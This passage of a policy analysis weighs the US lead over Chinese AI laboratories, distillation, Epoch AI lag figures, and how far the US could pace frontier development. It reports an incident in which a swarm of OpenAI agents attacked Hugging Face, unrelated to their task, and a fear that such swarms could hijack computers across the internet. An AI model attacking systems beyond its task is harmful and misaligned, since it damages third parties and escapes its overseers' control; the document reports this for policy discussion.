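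A related worry goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Ho mentions in a footnote. If a follower can copy an invention at little cost, the inventor earns less from it and has less reason to invest in the next one. OpenAI has shown some concern about copying. Its terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models, and when it launched o1 in September 2024, it withheld the model's full reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Altman seemed unconcerned in early 2025, however. The Hill quotes him as saying "People will distill our models" and adding that this was fine. Nobody has shown that any American laboratory has cut its research because of copying.

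The effect of published methods is more plausible but just as hard to measure. American laboratories learn from DeepSeek's papers, but they rarely disclose what goes into their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much time or compute the papers have saved them.

### The frontier and the lag since 2024

The frontier should have risen faster after R1 if Chinese competition had greatly sped up the American laboratories, but its pace shows no obvious change. Since September 2024, the record score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year. Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but dates it to April 2024, with a 90% interval that ends in August 2024, five months before R1. Reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning are more likely than Chinese competition to have caused it.

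Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 can also be used to calculate how far behind each new Chinese record-holder was on the day of its release. The table gives the lag by the interval method, for eight models that were the best in China when they came out:

| Model | Release | Score | Lag in months | Points behind the American leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.1 | 3.0 to 4.2 | 7.6 |
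| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 to 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 to 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | 5.2 |

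These lags are shorter than a daily average would be, because the lag grows between releases. The lags rise and fall without a clear trend. Whether the Chinese models improved faster than the American frontier depends on the starting model. They gained 15.5 points a year from Qwen2.5-72B to Kimi K3, which is slightly faster, but 11.9 points a year from R1 to Kimi K3, which is slightly slower.

If Chinese laboratories mostly follow American ones, their lag should be steady. Their pace would depend on how quickly the leaders find things worth copying, and their own research priorities would make little difference until they tried to overtake. But a roughly constant ratio of US to Chinese compute would also produce a steady lag, even if nobody copied anything.

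The record also cannot show how fast AI would have progressed if DeepSeek had never released R1, or if Alibaba had spent its delivery compute on research. American companies were competing with one another throughout, and their compute was growing. Chinese competition may have sped progress up slightly while other factors made it harder, which would leave the trend line straight. The data make a large, sudden effect of R1 on the frontier unlikely, but they would not reveal a small or gradual one.

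### AI that helps with AI research

Past progress is a poor guide if AI begins to do much of the research. Ho calls this a wildcard, because frontier companies can run more copies of better models than their competitors. Their lead could then grow even if the compute ratio stayed the same. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, among the ways the United States might widen the gap.

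How much it widens depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI makes a share *p* of research *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Suppose that AI helps with only 30% of research work, such as writing code, and that the leading laboratory's model makes this part ten times faster and the follower's makes it five times faster. Research as a whole then goes 1.37 times as fast at the leader and 1.32 times as fast at the follower. If the two would otherwise have kept pace, the lag grows by about half a month a year. If AI can help with 90% of the work, research goes 5.3 and 3.6 times as fast, and the lag grows by almost four months a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a better coding assistant alone might not change the lag much, because people still have to choose the experiments and the chips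 still take weeks to run them.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In January, Yao said that Claude was writing 95% of the code for its own project. He works for a competitor, so he had no reason to flatter Anthropic, but writing code is only part of research. In April, Ho judged the gains from AI assistance "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The public record up to the summer fits Ho's description: Claude Fable 5 set a new high of 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in June, only half a point above the straight trend line. However, gains inside the laboratories would take some time to appear in released models, and they may already be offsetting the increasing difficulty of research.

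Chinese laboratories can use AI in their research too. ChinaTalk notes that AI research is mostly software work, where Chinese models are closest to American ones. Anthropic says Alibaba has used Claude for AI research. A Chinese laboratory can therefore get much of the benefit of AI-assisted research as long as American companies sell their best models or Chinese models are nearly as good at the work. It would fall behind faster if American laboratories kept a much stronger research model to themselves. It would also fall behind faster if progress came mainly from running thousands of AI researchers at once, because it does not have enough chips for that.

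## How far the lead would allow the United States to slow down

Some of the people building AI are worried about AI that helps to build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build better AI. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

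He proposes pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees would check that they did. Anthropic has promised to admit such evaluators regardless of what its rivals do. Limiting the rate of progress would require an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and that agreement would not bind Chinese laboratories.

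In January, Amodei told a panel in Davos that the United States could not slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he thought there was some room to slow down, but Qian quotes him as saying that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than the American lead.

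### The lead as a budget of time

If the United States leads by seven months and China keeps its present speed, American laboratories can delay their later models by a total of seven months before China draws level, however they spread out the delay. They could stop completely for seven months, or work at half speed for 14 months and do only seven months' worth of work in that time.

That is less than Amodei wants. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

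His limit rests on three assumptions: that China's speed does not depend on America's, that somebody knows how large the lead is, and that losing it at any moment would be decisive. Dropping the assumption about China's speed changes the arithmetic a great deal. Let *d* be the share of an American slowdown that passes on to Chinese laboratories. If *d* is 0, they carry on regardless, and if it is 1, they slow down exactly as much. Then:

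longest delay = lead ÷ (1 − d)

If half of a US slowdown passes on to China (*d* = 0.5), a seven-month lead allows the United States to delay by 14 months. A one-year delay requires a *d* of at least 0.42, and a two-year delay requires at least 0.71.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Those figures imply a *d* between one-third and two-thirds. They are judgements rather than measurements, but if they are right, Amodei would get his extra year.

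### Limits on compute and automated research

ChinaTalk's essay on an American slowdown estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones. It concludes that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead more easily than people often assume, and could therefore regulate its laboratories even without an agreement with China.

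In one of the essay's two scenarios, rules limit the resources American laboratories may use for research, such as compute or AI that automates the work. ChinaTalk expects these limits to take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute sets a laboratory back less than one might expect. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lag formula implies that a laboratory loses about three months of progress by halving its research compute and about ten months by cutting it 90%.

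AI Futures Project proposes a severe version of such a rule. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, with the results and most of the code made public so that nobody gains much by disguising other research as safety work. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities, and AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would accidentally contribute the equivalent of another 5%, for a total of 10%. Anthropic, which kept at least 66% of its compute for itself in the first half of 2026, would lose about eight months of progress by going down to 10%.

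If Chinese laboratories kept their current pace, the slowdown would use up the whole seven-month lead. If half of the slowdown passed on to them, about three months would remain. Even this may be too optimistic over several years, because the formula uses the usual rate of algorithmic improvement, and a laboratory with so little compute for research would probably find fewer improvements.

Another AI Futures Project proposal would let companies use an AI model in their research only after a delay, perhaps nine months, from the end of its training. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are also about nine months behind American ones, after allowing for unreleased models. Under this rule, American researchers would therefore have AI assistants roughly as good as the best Chinese models. They would keep their advantage in chips but lose the advantage of better assistants, which might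 otherwise compound. Chinese researchers could even have better assistants than American researchers if they used newer American models that were on sale.

### Holding models back for longer

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American laboratories keep developing models at full speed but test each one for longer before releasing it. Capabilities inside the laboratories grow as fast as before, so this is not strictly pacing, but according to ChinaTalk, American regulation is heading this way.

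Suppose that the best American model, released or not, is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, and that American laboratories hold new models for two months. The public gap is then seven months. Now they add six months to the holding time. The results depend on how much of that delay passes on to China:

| Share of the six-month delay that passes on to China | Public gap in months | Internal gap in months |
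|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | 7 | 9 |
| 100% | 7 | 15 |
| 50% | 4 | 12 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 0% | 1 | 9 |

If American laboratories delay releases by six months and Chinese laboratories depend entirely on those releases, Chinese progress is also delayed by six months. The public gap stays the same and the internal gap grows to 15 months. If Chinese laboratories do not depend on American releases at all, the public gap nearly disappears, but the internal gap stays at nine months. ChinaTalk likewise expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

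The internal gap does little to help an American company or hospital protect itself against hackers. With no dependence, it would be using models only a month ahead of the Chinese ones, which may be free to download.

Longer delays in releasing American models work less well, because they can set Chinese laboratories back only by as much as those laboratories gain from following American models. On ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese laboratories would be about 13.5 months behind American releases if they gained nothing this way. Holding back releases for an extra 12 months would reduce the public gap to about 1.5 months, even if Chinese laboratories now depend heavily on American models. If the extra delay exceeded about 13.5 months, the best model on the market would be Chinese.

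The change would also look alarming at first. Suppose that Chinese laboratories always take seven months to match a released American model. During the six months without American releases, they would keep improving at their usual speed by learning from models that were already available. The gap between released American and Chinese models would shrink to about one month of progress, and it would not return to seven months until 13 months after the policy began. A government would have to maintain the policy despite many reports that China had caught up.

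Delays would also cost American laboratories revenue. ChinaTalk argues that the lost business would not necessarily go to Chinese companies, though less revenue could still mean fewer chips for later models.

### Why the room may be smaller

All these results depend on *d*, which nobody has measured. Estimates of how much distillation helps vary widely, and China's dependence could fall during a slowdown, because a laboratory with nothing new to copy has more reason to try its own ideas. DeepSeek and Moonshot have already developed new methods, and a longer slowdown would give them more time to develop others.

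Withholding a model does not keep its methods secret either. According to ChinaTalk, ideas can also spread through spies, researchers' blog posts and conversations at San Francisco house parties. Theft of the weights would be worse, since it could close a 15-month internal gap at once. Withholding a model for eight months instead of two also gives thieves four times as long to steal a model better than any on sale.

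AI Futures Project argues that the danger of theft is a reason to go slower. American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined state, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China may steal it almost immediately. If they held back capabilities while they improved security, the United States could have a larger lead when it builds superhuman AI. This is plausible, but only if companies use the time for security.

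Chinese laboratories could also keep using many American models. Limits on compute would leave current models on sale, and release delays would leave older ones available. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some of these resellers also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. American companies now hide their models' reasoning, but ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions.

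The uncertainty about the lead is also large compared with any lead the United States could give up by slowing down. Most measured lags are between four and eight months, and the correction for unreleased models is a guess. A government that believed it had an eight-month lead might allow a six-month slowdown, expecting to stay two months ahead. If the lead was really four months and China did not slow down, the United States would end up two months behind.

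AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But the United States would have to notice in time, which might be difficult if a Chinese laboratory kept its best model private, as DeepSeek's new policy allows. Training a new American model could then take about three more months. Reserving three months for this would leave four months for slowing down if the lead were seven months, or one month if it were four.

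### How large a lead would be enough

One option is to widen the lead before slowing down. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped Chinese laboratories from getting American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and from distilling American models. In its favourable scenario, China would take until 2029 or 2030 to match American models released in 2028. Amodei's later essay also supports tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

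The lower end of Anthropic's range is believable. Under the lag formula, the current compute gap between the leading laboratories already implies a lag of 12 months without distillation. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, roughly double the national ratio of 5.3 in late 2025. If the ratio between laboratories also doubled, the lag would be about 15 months.

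A lag of 24 months is much harder to reach, because at 15-fold yearly growth it corresponds to a compute ratio of 225. Chinese laboratories could fall that far behind at a lower ratio if they also stopped learning from American methods, but chip controls cannot prevent them from reading papers or hiring people.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, puts the lead at six to nine months and says that every month counts. His estimate is close to ChinaTalk's, but he draws the opposite conclusion. If every month of lead is valuable in itself, the United States has none to give up for safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has also rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

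Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. In Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei himself wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", which is difficult to combine with giving up some of it to slow down. Pacing is also supposed to slow some of the ways to enlarge the lead, such as using AI to build better AI.

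Qian attributes the lack of a stopping point to anxiety about China's other strengths, and argues that few of them would matter during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. There is also no general exodus of researchers to China. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She fears that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

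Her argument explains why a larger lead might not lead to a slowdown, but it does not show that the present lead is large enough to allow one. Whether it is depends partly on what would happen if China took the lead for a while. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American policy under President Biden partly to the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. If that is true, being ahead matters most when AGI is first built, and the United States could safely give up some of its lead before then, but nobody knows when that will be.

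Anthropic's paper takes a less absolute view, saying that calling the competition a race can falsely suggest there is a finish line. But it gives a reason to fear even a short Chinese lead: if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic did, the Chinese government would have had first use of it. With early access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same head start could have exploited such bugs instead.

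That would be serious, but it would not amount to permanent dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in one model would become military domination. He notes that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. If a temporary loss of the lead is damaging but recoverable, a government can weigh that damage against the safety it gains from slowing down. Amodei's limit can then be read as a warning of increasing damage rather than a fixed boundary.

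### An agreement with China

Some safety measures would use up little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. It adds that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause as well. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, calls for a treaty that China would also have to sign.

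If both countries slowed down, the lead would no longer limit how far the United States could slow. AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, but years and potentially decades through an international agreement. Such an agreement would be much harder to enforce, because each government would need to check how the other's laboratories used their chips and make sure that the other was not hiding data centres. AI Futures Project suggests starting with American rules, partly because China might follow voluntarily and partly because the experience would help with a later agreement.

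Beijing's first reaction to pacing was hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's essay also calls for tighter chip controls. The measures meant to give the United States room to slow down could make China less willing to slow down too.

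The two governments nevertheless agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances. If so, they might also reduce the uncertainty about the lead.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries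 to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his government had issued its rule on remote access to chips, and two Chinese ministries objected to it, according to Global Times'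 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

None of these commitments limits how fast either country may develop AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such talks. But Chan said an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
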